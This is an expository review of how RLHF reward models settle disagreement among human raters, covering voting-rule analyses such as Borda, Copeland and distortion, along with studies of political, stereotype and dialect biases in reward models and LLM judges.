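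β also determines which majority wins when the raters and the base model disagree. Their two favourite answers are equally likely when β equals the score lead divided by the logarithm of the base model's odds. In the left-hand column of the table, this happens at β = 0.39. The base model's favourite is more likely above that value, and the raters' favourite below it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL and entropy penalties prevent collapse, but only in the sense that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the base model could give. That probability can be as low as one in a million, so the proof does not contradict the argument above. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) points out that the standard objective is equivalent to staying as close as possible to the base model while reaching a set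 average reward. A few high-scoring answers can be enough to reach that average. The paper instead proposes maximising entropy subject to a minimum level of quality.

When two answers get equal scores, their relative frequency stays the same as in the base model, so an answer that was 15 times as common as the other stays 15 times as common. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every good answer to be common, but it doesn't favour the more common answer any more than the base model did.

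Actual training can go further than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2 at random and gave both the same reward. They tried several penalty weights, and all but one of the standard runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model favoured. The formula can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because 1 would still be more likely at the optimum.

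Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer an explanation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. The more often a model produces an answer, the more training it gets on that answer. In their simplified model without a penalty, the strength of the push towards an answer is its current probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the average. Suppose 54% of outputs argue for votes at sixteen, 36% argue against and 10% are useless. The arguments all score 1 and the useless outputs score 0, so the average is 0.9. The push is 0.054 for the first view and 0.036 for the second, so the first view's lead grows even though both views score the same. If all the outputs scored the same, the probabilities would not change. A view that is common in the base model could therefore gain share even when raters are evenly split, as long as training is also weeding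 out bad answers.

To correct this, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often that outcome appears in the current group of samples. In a simple grid world with several equally good destinations, ordinary GRPO ended up going mostly to one despite an entropy bonus, while the corrected version reached them all. They did not test it on contested questions, where a developer would first need a way to identify the view each answer expresses.

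### Questions with a correct answer

Matching the raters' split is a poor goal when one answer is right, as in Rafailov and colleagues' hypothetical case of a widespread misconception. If most raters choose the right answer, concentrating on the majority answer filters out the others' mistakes, much as a majority vote does. Slocum and colleagues suggest this may be why quality fell at high values of α. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and much of that disagreement may be random error.

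Their results in mathematics show the trade-off. On easy school problems, standard DPO was right 34% of the time on a single attempt, and SPL with α only slightly above β was right 24% of the time. On hard problems with 128 attempts each, SPL solved 58% and DPO 49%, because more varied attempts are more likely to include one that works.

The natural reply is that the target should depend on the kind of question. Xiao and colleagues call for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinions or preferences. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues more generally that similar outputs are a problem for some tasks and not for others, so measures and remedies should vary with the task.

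To apply this, developers need to know why raters disagree. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of disagreement: noise, which comes from inattention, mistakes and unclear guidelines, and signal, which arises when raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Developers can't tell the two apart from raters' choices alone, but raters' reasons can help.

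*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that some raters had labelled as hate speech and others as merely offensive. The raters had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. The average overlap between two raters' highlights was about the same whether they chose different labels (0.59) or the same label (0.57). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. This makes careless reading an unlikely explanation for most of the disagreement, though unclear guidelines about what counts as hate speech could produce the same pattern.

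Neither preference matching nor SPL, as tested, distinguishes between kinds of question. Xiao and colleagues' threshold depends on how probable an answer is, and Slocum and colleagues use one value of α for every prompt in a training run. Sorting prompts by kind first would help with the clear cases, but many prompts are mixed. "Should the minimum wage rise?" involves both a factual dispute about job losses and a choice between values, so a model may need to follow the evidence on the first and keep a spread of answers on the second.

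## How does a reward model settle disagreement among raters?

When 70% of raters prefer one answer to another, a reward model can represent the split exactly by scoring the first answer 0.85 points higher. With three or more answers, raters who disagree often produce splits that no set of scores can match. The fitted scores then get some comparisons wrong, and which answer scores highest depends on how the fitting method weighs these errors against each other. Fitting a single set of scores to raters who disagree is therefore a voting rule.

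### Ranking by average win rate

Suppose answer A argues for letting sixteen-year-olds vote, answer B argues against it, and answer C sets out both sides. A 51% majority of raters ranks them A, C, B from best to worst, and the other 49% rank them C, B, A. Each pair comes up equally often, and raters always choose the answer they rank higher.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
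|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (for) | – | 51% | 51% | 0.51 |
| B (against) | 49% | – | 0% | 0.245 |
| C (both sides) | 49% | 100% | – | 0.745 |

The last column is each answer's score under the Borda rule, which ranks options by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival. C wins easily, although a majority of raters prefer A to C. A beats every other answer head to head, which makes it a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda rule can fail to select such an option.

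An idealised Bradley-Terry reward model ranks outputs by the Borda rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), though the central equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. A short proof by Halpern and colleagues assumes unlimited comparisons, a separate score for every output, and pairs whose two members are drawn independently from the same pool.

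Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z, and σ for the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training looks for the scores r that make the raters' choices most probable. At the best fit, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. For every output y, this gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

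where z is a random output from the pool. The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side is the win rate that the reward model predicts for y. It depends on y only through r(y), and it rises as r(y) rises. An output with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the other way round.

The fitted reward model matches each output's average win rate but can be badly wrong about particular pairs. In the example, C's reward is 0.71 points above A's and 1.51 above B's, which predicts that C beats A 67% of the time and B 82% of the time. The true rates are 49% and 100%. The predicted and true rates have the same average, 74.5%.

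Best-of-N selection would return C whenever it was among the candidates. If the base model gives the three answers equally often, training with β = 0.1 makes C about 1,200 times as common as A. If raters had compared only A and C, the 51/49 split would have given A 60% of the outputs.

B causes the reversal, even though no rater ranks it first. Raters agree that C is better than B but disagree about whether A is better than B, so comparisons with B raise C's score more than A's. C overtakes A once B makes up more than 2% of the pool. The scores therefore depend on which answers the developer sampled for comparison, as well as on what raters think.

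### Broad acceptance and strong support

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. It tends to rank compromise answers, which no group of raters strongly objects to, above polarising ones. Suppose there are five answers, and 45% of raters rank one of them first while 55% rank it last. That answer beats each rival 45% of the time, so it scores 0.45. An answer that every rater ranks third always beats two of its four rivals, so it scores 0.5 and comes out ahead, even though it is nobody's favourite.

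Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an output's Borda score is the average percentile at which raters place it. They tested this in a small simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone. Options above 0.8 were worth twice their number to half the raters and nothing to the other half, so their average worth was still their own number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores rather than the average worth. Under the Borda rule, an option worth 0.9 on average but nothing to half the raters scores about 0.50, which is lower than the score of about 0.60 for an option worth 0.5 to everyone.

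It is debatable whether this is a fault. In the voting-age example, 49% of raters rank A last and none rank C last, and many people would call C the fairer result. Critics of the Borda rule reply that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. An even-handed answer can displace the arguments on both sides, even if most raters would rather read one of those arguments. This fits the hedging that Ouyang and colleagues noticed in InstructGPT, although they attributed it to their instructions to raters.

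Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the 51% who favour A pretend to like C least and report A, B, C, the scores become 0.51 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.49 for C, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. A contractor paid to follow instructions may not be much interested in misreporting, but an organised group of users voting on a public site might be.

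Sometimes no answer beats every other by majority. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. All three answers have a Borda score of 0.5 and get the same reward, so the reward model predicts an even split on every pair despite the two-thirds majorities. Training therefore leaves the answers' shares as they were in the base model.

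Real reward models don't meet the conditions of the proof exactly, but they blend conflicting standards. In HH-RLHF, some raters judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, and the reward model's input doesn't include which standard was used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52.4% of these prompts, one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so on 3.7%, and one trained on both did so on 25.1%. This shows that a single score hides the conflict, but not that the model follows the Borda rule in particular, because many voting rules would also produce an intermediate rate.

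### Taking a majority vote first

Many developers reduce raters' choices on each pair to the majority choice before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. In the voting-age example, A wins two contests, C one and B none, so A comes first. This step looks like data cleaning, but it changes the favoured answer from the balanced one to the one supporting votes at sixteen, even though the raters and their opinions are the same.

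The Copeland rule counts a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one. Among the five answers above, the one that 45% of raters rank first now loses all four of its contests and finishes last, whereas with 55% in favour it would win all four and finish first. The scores also move further apart, because A now always beats C in the data, and a larger lead for A always fits such data better. Only early stopping or an explicit penalty on large scores keeps the lead finite. A view held by just under half of raters can therefore do worse under the Copeland rule than under the Borda rule, while one held by just over half can do much better.

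Most comparisons for InstructGPT had only one rater, too few for a majority vote. A single rater's choice is a random draw from the preferences of all raters, so over many comparisons the data still reflect how evenly raters are divided, and the Borda rule applies.

### Paraphrases

Suppose the pool contains only A and B, and 55% of raters prefer A. A then has the higher score. Now suppose the pool also contains B2, a paraphrase of B that every rater finds slightly worse than B but that does just as well against A.

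| Answer | Score with two answers | Score with the paraphrase added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.725 |
| B2 | – | 0.225 |

B now beats A comfortably because it wins every comparison with its own paraphrase, even though no rater has changed their mind about the voting age. If the base model argues for each side half the time, adding the paraphrase reduces view A's share of the outputs after training with β = 0.1 from 88% to about 1%.

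The reversal happens only if enough raters agree on which wording of B is better. If they split evenly between B and B2, both score 0.475 and A stays ahead. B overtakes A once more than 65% of raters prefer B to B2. If raters agree on how to rank ten versions of B, the best version scores 0.945, although the ten average 0.495. Strong selection can therefore favour view B even though its average score is lower than A's.

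This matters for language models because their samples tend to cluster around a few answers, each in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of wordings reflects how the developer sampled and filtered outputs as much as what people prefer. A view that the sampling model phrases in many ways can therefore gain an advantage over one it phrases in only one way, because the best wording of the first view also wins comparisons against its weaker wordings. Developers can easily merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to handle. Giving less weight to answers that resemble many others requires a way to measure how similar two answers are.

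### When everyone agrees and the score does not

So far, each output's score could take any value, regardless of the other scores. A real reward model calculates all scores with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. The simplest case is a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of an output's features.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, illustrate the restriction with three outputs placed along a line. A linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings, one for each direction. Suppose the only feature is how far an answer supports votes at sixteen, with 0 for B, 1 for C and 2 for A. No linear reward can then put C, the balanced answer, first. When fitted to the comparisons in the first example, a linear reward ranks the answers A, C, B, whereas a reward model that can give each answer any score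 ranks them C, A, B.

A reward model can contradict a unanimous preference when the scores it can assign are restricted. This can't happen when the model can give each output any score, because an output that every rater prefers to another has the higher Borda score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee fails for linear rewards, under both the Bradley-Terry model and broad generalisations of it.

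This version of their counterexample uses two features, advocacy (how strongly an answer argues for the change) and evidence (how much it cites). Suppose 60% of raters like both features equally, while 40% want less advocacy and don't care about evidence. Answer X scores 2 for advocacy and 1 for evidence, Y scores 1 for each, and Z scores 0 for each. The 60% rank them X, Y, Z and the 40% rank them Z, Y, X.

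Every pair splits 60/40 in the same direction, so the three scores are evenly spaced in the best fit. X and Y differ by one unit of advocacy, while Y and Z differ by one unit of advocacy and one of evidence. The two score gaps can be equal only if evidence has a weight of zero.

A near-copy of Z could have slightly less advocacy (−0.01) and slightly more evidence (+0.02). The 60% prefer it to Z because the gain in evidence outweighs the loss of advocacy, and the 40% prefer it because it has less advocacy. The reward model counts only advocacy, so it scores the near-copy below Z. Ge and colleagues add a near-copy of every answer to the training data, which keeps the comparisons balanced. If the differences are small enough, the fitted weights hardly change, and the model still reverses the raters' unanimous preference.

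Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on how much score the model can assign. Disagreement penalises large scores, so the fit assigns what it can to differences that are large or come up often. In the example, the big dispute over advocacy takes up all the available score, and a small improvement that everyone would welcome gets none.

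A more flexible reward model does not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one. They show that it holds for linear rewards in an idealised case where the compared outputs differ by equal amounts and in all directions equally often. Even in that case, the reward can rank a pair against the majority's preference.

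These proofs show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Large reward models learn their own features and have billions of parameters. A large group of raters will also rarely be unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the result more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, and one answer is better on all of them.

Nasipuri and colleagues developed a method that penalises a linear reward for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong. On a dataset of human deliberation, the resulting reward made 16.12% fewer such errors in total than a linear Bradley-Terry reward. This is some evidence that ordinary fitting makes avoidable errors on real data as well as in constructed examples, at least when the reward is linear.

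### Strength of feeling

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to advise students on university admission, and asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to show that comparisons leave out how much an answer matters to each user. If 80% of the users are well off, most will prefer other content, and training will make the chatbot mention the grant less. The well-off users gain a little, but the low-income users lose information that could decide whether they can afford to study. If mentioning the grant is worth 10 to each low-income user and −1 to each of the others, the average benefit is 1.2, but the answer that mentions it wins only 20% of comparisons.

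Raters' choices contain some information about how strong their preferences are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people with a mild preference sometimes choose the other option, while people with a strong one almost never do. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how little this helps. In its example, 70% of users prefer an option by just one point, and 30% strongly oppose it. The 70% choose it 73% of the time, which gives it 51% of all choices even if the other 30% never choose it. The reward model therefore scores it higher whether the 30% would lose 3 points or 3,000.

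Aouad and colleagues also worked out each rater's influence for a linear reward when the differences between the compared outputs follow a normal distribution. The fitted reward averages the raters' preferences, weighting each rater by the average variance of their choices. Raters who are nearly indifferent get the most weight, and the weight falls as choices become more certain. Someone who cares ten times as much as another rater therefore has far less than ten times the influence.

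If each person makes only one comparison, a 50/50 split looks the same whether everyone is indifferent or two equal camps feel strongly. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person would be enough to tell such populations apart.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank outputs by average benefit using only anonymous comparisons, however many there are. They also found that the ordinary fit, which follows the Borda rule, generally gives the same ranking as average benefit if people's disagreements vary independently and by the same amount from one output to the next. That condition may be reasonable for differences of taste in style, but it is unlikely to hold for a question like the one about the Pell Grant, where one answer matters enormously to one group and the other answers don't.

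Limiting the influence of strong preferences also has an advantage, because a rule that counted their full intensity would let a small group outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Whether the Borda rule is unfair to a minority therefore depends partly on whether the minority's strong preference reflects a serious need, which comparisons can't show.

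### How much average benefit does this cost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average benefit to users and the average benefit a method delivers. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means it may deliver only half of that.

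In Gölz and colleagues' model, each output gives each user a benefit between 0 and 1. Each user chooses between two outputs according to their own Bradley-Terry model, which multiplies the difference in benefit by a number s. (Gölz and colleagues call this number β, but it is not the penalty weight.) The larger s is, the more reliably a user picks the output that benefits them more. With s = 4.6, a user picks an output with benefit 1 over one with benefit 0 99% of the time.

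Some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose 2.3% of users get a benefit of 1 from a special output and nothing from the others, while the remaining users get 0.01 from every output except the special one. With s = 4.6, every pair of outputs splits 50/50, because the small group's strong preferences offset the weak preferences of everyone else. The special output gives 2.34 times the average benefit of any other, but the comparisons give no way to identify it. For large s, this minimum distortion is about s/2.

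Without a KL penalty, RLHF always returns the Borda winner. Its distortion is then at most the square of the unavoidable minimum, a bound of about 5.5 for s = 4.6. For large s, its distortion is at least about s. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves the minimum.

The disputed result concerns RLHF when it has to stay close to a base model. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with s. Their construction has three outputs:

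| Output | Benefit to most users | Benefit to a tiny minority | In the comparison data | In the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/s | 0 | rare | about half |
| b | 0 | 1 | rare | about half |
| c | 1 | 0 | very common | almost never |

Nearly all the comparisons involving a or b are against c, and both usually lose. But the minority likes b strongly and is just large enough to give b a few more wins against c than a gets, so b has the higher reward. The base model almost never produces c, so training can only select between a and b, and it selects b. Users then get about a sixth of the average benefit they would have had from a when s = 4.6, and about 1/640 of it when s = 10.

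Here the reward model favours the output that a tiny minority likes, which leaves nearly everyone else worse off. Average benefit can therefore be poor even when the majority does not dominate.

The loss can even be unlimited if the two outputs in a comparison are not independent draws. Gölz and colleagues see this as a practical concern because Chatbot Arena, which ranks models with the same kind of fit, deliberately shows users new and highly ranked models more often.

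Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the base model, and is not inherent to RLHF. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and the first had left open what happens when the data and the base model match.

Oko and colleagues analyse RLHF with clipped rewards, which keep scores within fixed limits. In what they call a representative case, distortion grows roughly as s × B, where B limits the natural logarithm of the ratio between an output's frequency in the comparison data and in the base model, whichever is larger. A mismatch of up to 10 times gives B = 2.3, and one of up to 1,000 times gives only 6.9. If the comparison data match the base model, distortion is proportional to s, and no method can guarantee slower growth. In their plain-language summary, they conclude that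 RLHF "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences".

The two results are compatible, because the exponential loss requires an output that is very common in the comparisons and almost absent from the base model. A developer can largely avoid this by collecting comparisons on the base model's own outputs. There is less protection when one model is trained on comparisons of another model's answers, as when Xiao and colleagues trained Llama and OPT models on HH-RLHF, whose answers came from Anthropic's models.

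However, low distortion would not guarantee a fair mix of views. Suppose one answer gives nine users in ten a benefit of 1 and the tenth nothing, while another gives everyone 0.8. A model that always returns the first answer achieves the best possible average, 0.9, and so has a distortion of 1, but a tenth of its users get nothing. Gölz and colleagues call high average benefit "necessary, but not sufficient" when users disagree.

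Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, therefore calculate how much each person or group gains or loses from a model's choices. A developer can then maximise the average benefit while keeping every group's loss below a set limit. In the example, a developer who set the limit to rule out leaving anyone with nothing would choose the second answer, whose average benefit is 0.1 lower.

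## Whose opinions do reward models score highest?

A reward model scores any text, even on questions where a chatbot may refuse to give an opinion. Researchers can therefore test directly which views the reward model favours. They enter opposing statements, or every possible answer to a survey question, and compare the scores.

### Scores compared with survey answers

Elle compared seven open reward models with the demographic groups in the Pew surveys. A reward model's percentage for each answer is the exponential of that answer's score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the answers to the question. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

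The Pew questions have ordered answers, for example from "a very good thing" to "a very bad thing", so Elle used the Wasserstein distance. This measures how many steps along the scale people would have to move, on average, to turn one set of percentages into the other. To calculate alignment, Elle divided this distance by the largest possible distance, subtracted the result from 1, and averaged over all questions. Suppose a question about voting at sixteen has four answers, from strongly in favour to strongly against. If the reward model's percentages are 40, 30, 20 and 10 and a group's are 10, 20, 30 and 40, the average move is one step out of a possible three, so alignment on that question is 0.67.

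Elle also used PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and people from many parts of the world. Its answers have no natural order, so Elle used a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance. Alignment with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver reward model to 0.930 for a 7-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant. Alignment varied more between reward models than between demographic groups.

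These figures partly reflect how widely a model spreads its scores. Suppose a group splits 60/40 on a question with two answers. A reward model that scores both answers equally gets an alignment of 0.91 on the PRISM measure. One that scores the majority's answer far higher gets only 0.51, even though it ranks the answers in the same order as the group. The spread varies greatly between reward models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, compared sentences about various occupations that differed only in the pronoun's gender. The average gap in score was 0.002 points in one reward model and 27 in another.

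The order of the groups was more stable across reward models. Elle ranked the groups in the Pew data by their alignment with each reward model and found an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Agreement was highest when Elle compared only income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) or age groups (0.80), and much lower for education (0.42), ethnicity (0.30) and citizenship (0.05). The reward models aligned most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 and those who gave their political party as "Other" also ranked high. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked lowest.

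Part of this pattern could arise even if the reward models shared no opinions. A model that scored every answer equally would still align more with some groups than with others. On the measure used for the Pew data, its alignment would be 0.9 with a group split 60/40 and 0.6 with a group split 90/10. People at each political extreme tend to agree among themselves, so they would rank low for any reward model that spreads its percentages fairly evenly across the answers.

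Elle adds that training a language model with any reward model that encodes the same preference rankings "will yield the same outcomes". This is true of best-of-N selection but not of penalised training, which also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. The correlation of 0.67 also describes the ranking of groups, not of answers. Suppose one reward model's percentages are 60% for and 40% against votes at sixteen, and another's are 40% for and 60% against. Both are closer to a group split 50/50 than to one split 95/5, so they rank the two groups in the same order but favour opposite answers.

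Elle also tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups' opinions, for example by adding a description of a person's age or religion to the prompt. Three ways of doing this had only small effects, and most models matched the group better without the description. A service using one of these reward models could not make it reflect a user's opinions just by adding a description of that user to the prompt.

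### Matched political statements

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) looked for a left or right lean in reward models, and believe they were the first to find one. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, a dataset they call TwinViews-13k. The two statements in each pair are on the same topic and as similar as possible in style and length. They scored the statements with three public reward models trained on ordinary human preference data, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

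All three models gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score, and the gap was wider in the larger models. Size may not be the cause, because the models also differed in training data and methods. However, *Large Means Left* (2025) found that language models' own answers to statements from a German voting-advice tool also leaned left, and more so in larger models.

The lean varied widely by topic. The table's middle column shows the gap between the average scores of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, calculated from Fulay and colleagues' regression.

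| Topic | Standard reward models | Reward models trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 left | 0.07 left |
| Animal rights | 1.36 left | 0.01 left |
| Labour unions | 0.67 left | 0.23 left |
| Minimum wage | 0.60 left | 0.01 left |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.54 left | 0.12 left |
| Death penalty | 0.48 left | 0.15 right |
| Taxation | 0.13 right | 0.03 right |

Taxation is the only one of the 15 listed topics on which the standard reward models leaned right. The regression pools models whose scores may be on different scales, so the sizes are rough and the two columns can't be compared with each other.

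The right-hand column comes from an experiment on the source of the lean. Human preference data mix many aims, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained three sizes of model on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model scored left-leaning statements higher on average, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

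Fulay and colleagues checked two possible explanations for the left lean. The first was political content in the training data, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. They removed it before training. The second was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used words like "not" more often, a reward model might mistake one for the other. A simple model that sees only short sequences of words would then lean left too. It did so for the facts written by language models, but on the other three datasets its results were not clearly related to the full reward models' results. The cause is still unexplained. Fulay and colleagues suggest that models may learn during pretraining which issues are politicised, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also points to that stage.

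TwinViews has weaknesses as a test. A language model wrote both sides and may have argued one more naturally. Its categories of left and right are American. The statements are short and aren't replies to prompts, whereas reward models learn to score replies to prompts.

A model's apparent political lean can depend on the form of the test. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 language models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with the left and steadily less with parties further to the right. But when Barmettler asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referenda, their votes were centrist and inconsistent across languages. Two of the models voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative, which looks more like caution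 about change than a political lean. The study tested language models' own answers rather than reward models' scores, but it is a reason not to assume that a reward model's lean on one-sentence slogans carries over to detailed answers about policy.

### Stereotypes and social norms

Ghazaryan and Dönmez have since tested 27 reward models, including newer and larger ones, on stereotypes and moral norms, and examined five highly ranked models closely. In one test, each pair described two actions in the same situation, one following a social norm and one breaking it, without stating the norm. All five models scored the norm-following action higher in 88–95% of pairs. These models therefore contain much information about ordinary social expectations. But the dataset has only one "right" answer for each pair, so it can't be used to measure how models score actions when people disagree about the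 norm.

Another test followed a short description of a person with a sentence that either fitted a stereotype or contradicted it. Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, scored the stereotypical sentence higher in 51% of all pairs, but this average hides opposite leanings that cancelled out. The figure was 64% for gender and 58% for occupations, against 43% for race and 40% for religion. The religion figure comes from only 78 pairs and could be due to chance.

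Of the 16 models in the study built purely as reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the reverse. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven favoured the reverse. Thirteen of the 16 had scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward model quality, and the seven that favoured the reverse on race ranked highest among them. Higher-ranked models were no better at avoiding gender stereotypes. One explanation is that developers have corrected the biases they were looking for. But the reward models were also built on different language models, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the underlying model predicted stereotype avoidance better than rank did.

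A model can also look unbiased on one test and biased on another. ArmoRM-8B gave nearly the same score to a sentence whether its pronoun was male or female, but on the stereotype test it favoured gender stereotypes in two thirds of pairs, more than any of the other four models.

A reward model that avoids stereotypes can end up favouring irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, whereas the other four models did so in only 5–13%. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B's figure fell to 13%, and it went from avoiding stereotypes overall to slightly favouring them. Prompts mattered even more in a test of common-sense morality. INF-ORM-70B, the highest-ranked of the five, scored the acceptable action higher in 39% of properly matched pairs under one prompt and in more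 than 99% under another with explicit instructions. A reward model's score for a text without a realistic prompt, as in TwinViews, may therefore be a poor predictor of its score for the same text as an answer to a user.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train language models with these scores, but Gaebler and colleagues have shown that a stereotype in preference data can reach a model's outputs. In comparisons of job recommendations, they reversed a growing share of the choices to favour gender stereotypes. They fitted ordinary reward models to this data and used them to select answers for fine-tuning. As the share grew, the fine-tuned models recommended jobs along gender lines more often. The models also began to recommend films that way, although the training data included no films.

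### Dialect

People who hold the same view may express it in different dialects. If a reward model gives lower scores to one dialect, it also gives lower scores to the views its speakers express in that dialect.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used a set of rules to translate the prompts and answers in 1,843 RewardBench comparisons from mainstream English into African American Language. All 17 models then picked the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and a reward model that had correctly scored a refusal higher now gave the higher score to an answer that revealed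 the PIN.

All 17 reward models also scored the mainstream version of an answer above its translation into African American Language, even when the user's prompt was in that dialect. But the translations may have sounded odd, since speakers of the dialect who assessed part of the translation method rated it 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six reward models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American version higher and two showed no clear difference. Most of these texts were tweets with no prompt, which are also unusual input for a reward model. Mire and colleagues provide good evidence that reward models are less accurate on the translated text, but only mixed evidence that they give lower scores to the dialect itself.

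*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten newer reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models scored the same correct answer to each reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in mainstream English and once with it in African American English. Eight of the ten gave significantly different scores depending on the dialect. On average, scores were higher with mainstream English for algorithm problems, but with African American English for logic and planning. All these effects were small. In one family of reward models from the research institute AI2, the average gap favoured mainstream English before instruction tuning and African American English after it.

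The two studies are compatible, because Elle varied the dialect of the user's question, while Mire and colleagues also varied the dialect of the answer. It is debatable whether answers should match the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. If most speakers feel the same way, a reward model that favours answers in standard English matches their preferences, but it would still fail those who want replies in their own dialect.

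### Language models as judges

When a language model replaces human raters, what it rates as neutral can affect which answers are selected. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three language models rate three control responses, one clearly left-leaning, one clearly right-leaning and one balanced. On a scale where positive numbers mean left and negative numbers mean right, the average ratings were 50 for the left-leaning response, −62 for the right-leaning one and 15.5 for the balanced one. The models clearly distinguished the three, but on average they rated the balanced response as left of centre and the right-leaning one as more extreme than the left-leaning one.

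If a developer used these judges to find neutral answers and kept those rated closest to zero, the chosen answers would be somewhat to the right of the balanced control, so the result does not mean that selection by these judges would favour the left. The result also depends on a single balanced response, which may itself have leaned slightly left. The three judges agreed closely, but they could all share the same error.

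Other judges disagree sharply. *Clash of Languages* (2026) had models from Google, OpenAI and Cohere grade 2,419 pairs of political answers in several languages for even-handedness and refusal. The Google and OpenAI models largely agreed about refusals, with a correlation of 0.73, but Cohere's ratings correlated negatively with both (−0.35 and −0.49). A developer who switched judges could therefore reward answers that the first judge had penalised. The disagreements were concentrated in particular combinations of language and topic, so a check in English alone could miss them. Google's model rated its own answers very slightly less even-handed than the other two judges did, so it did not favour them.

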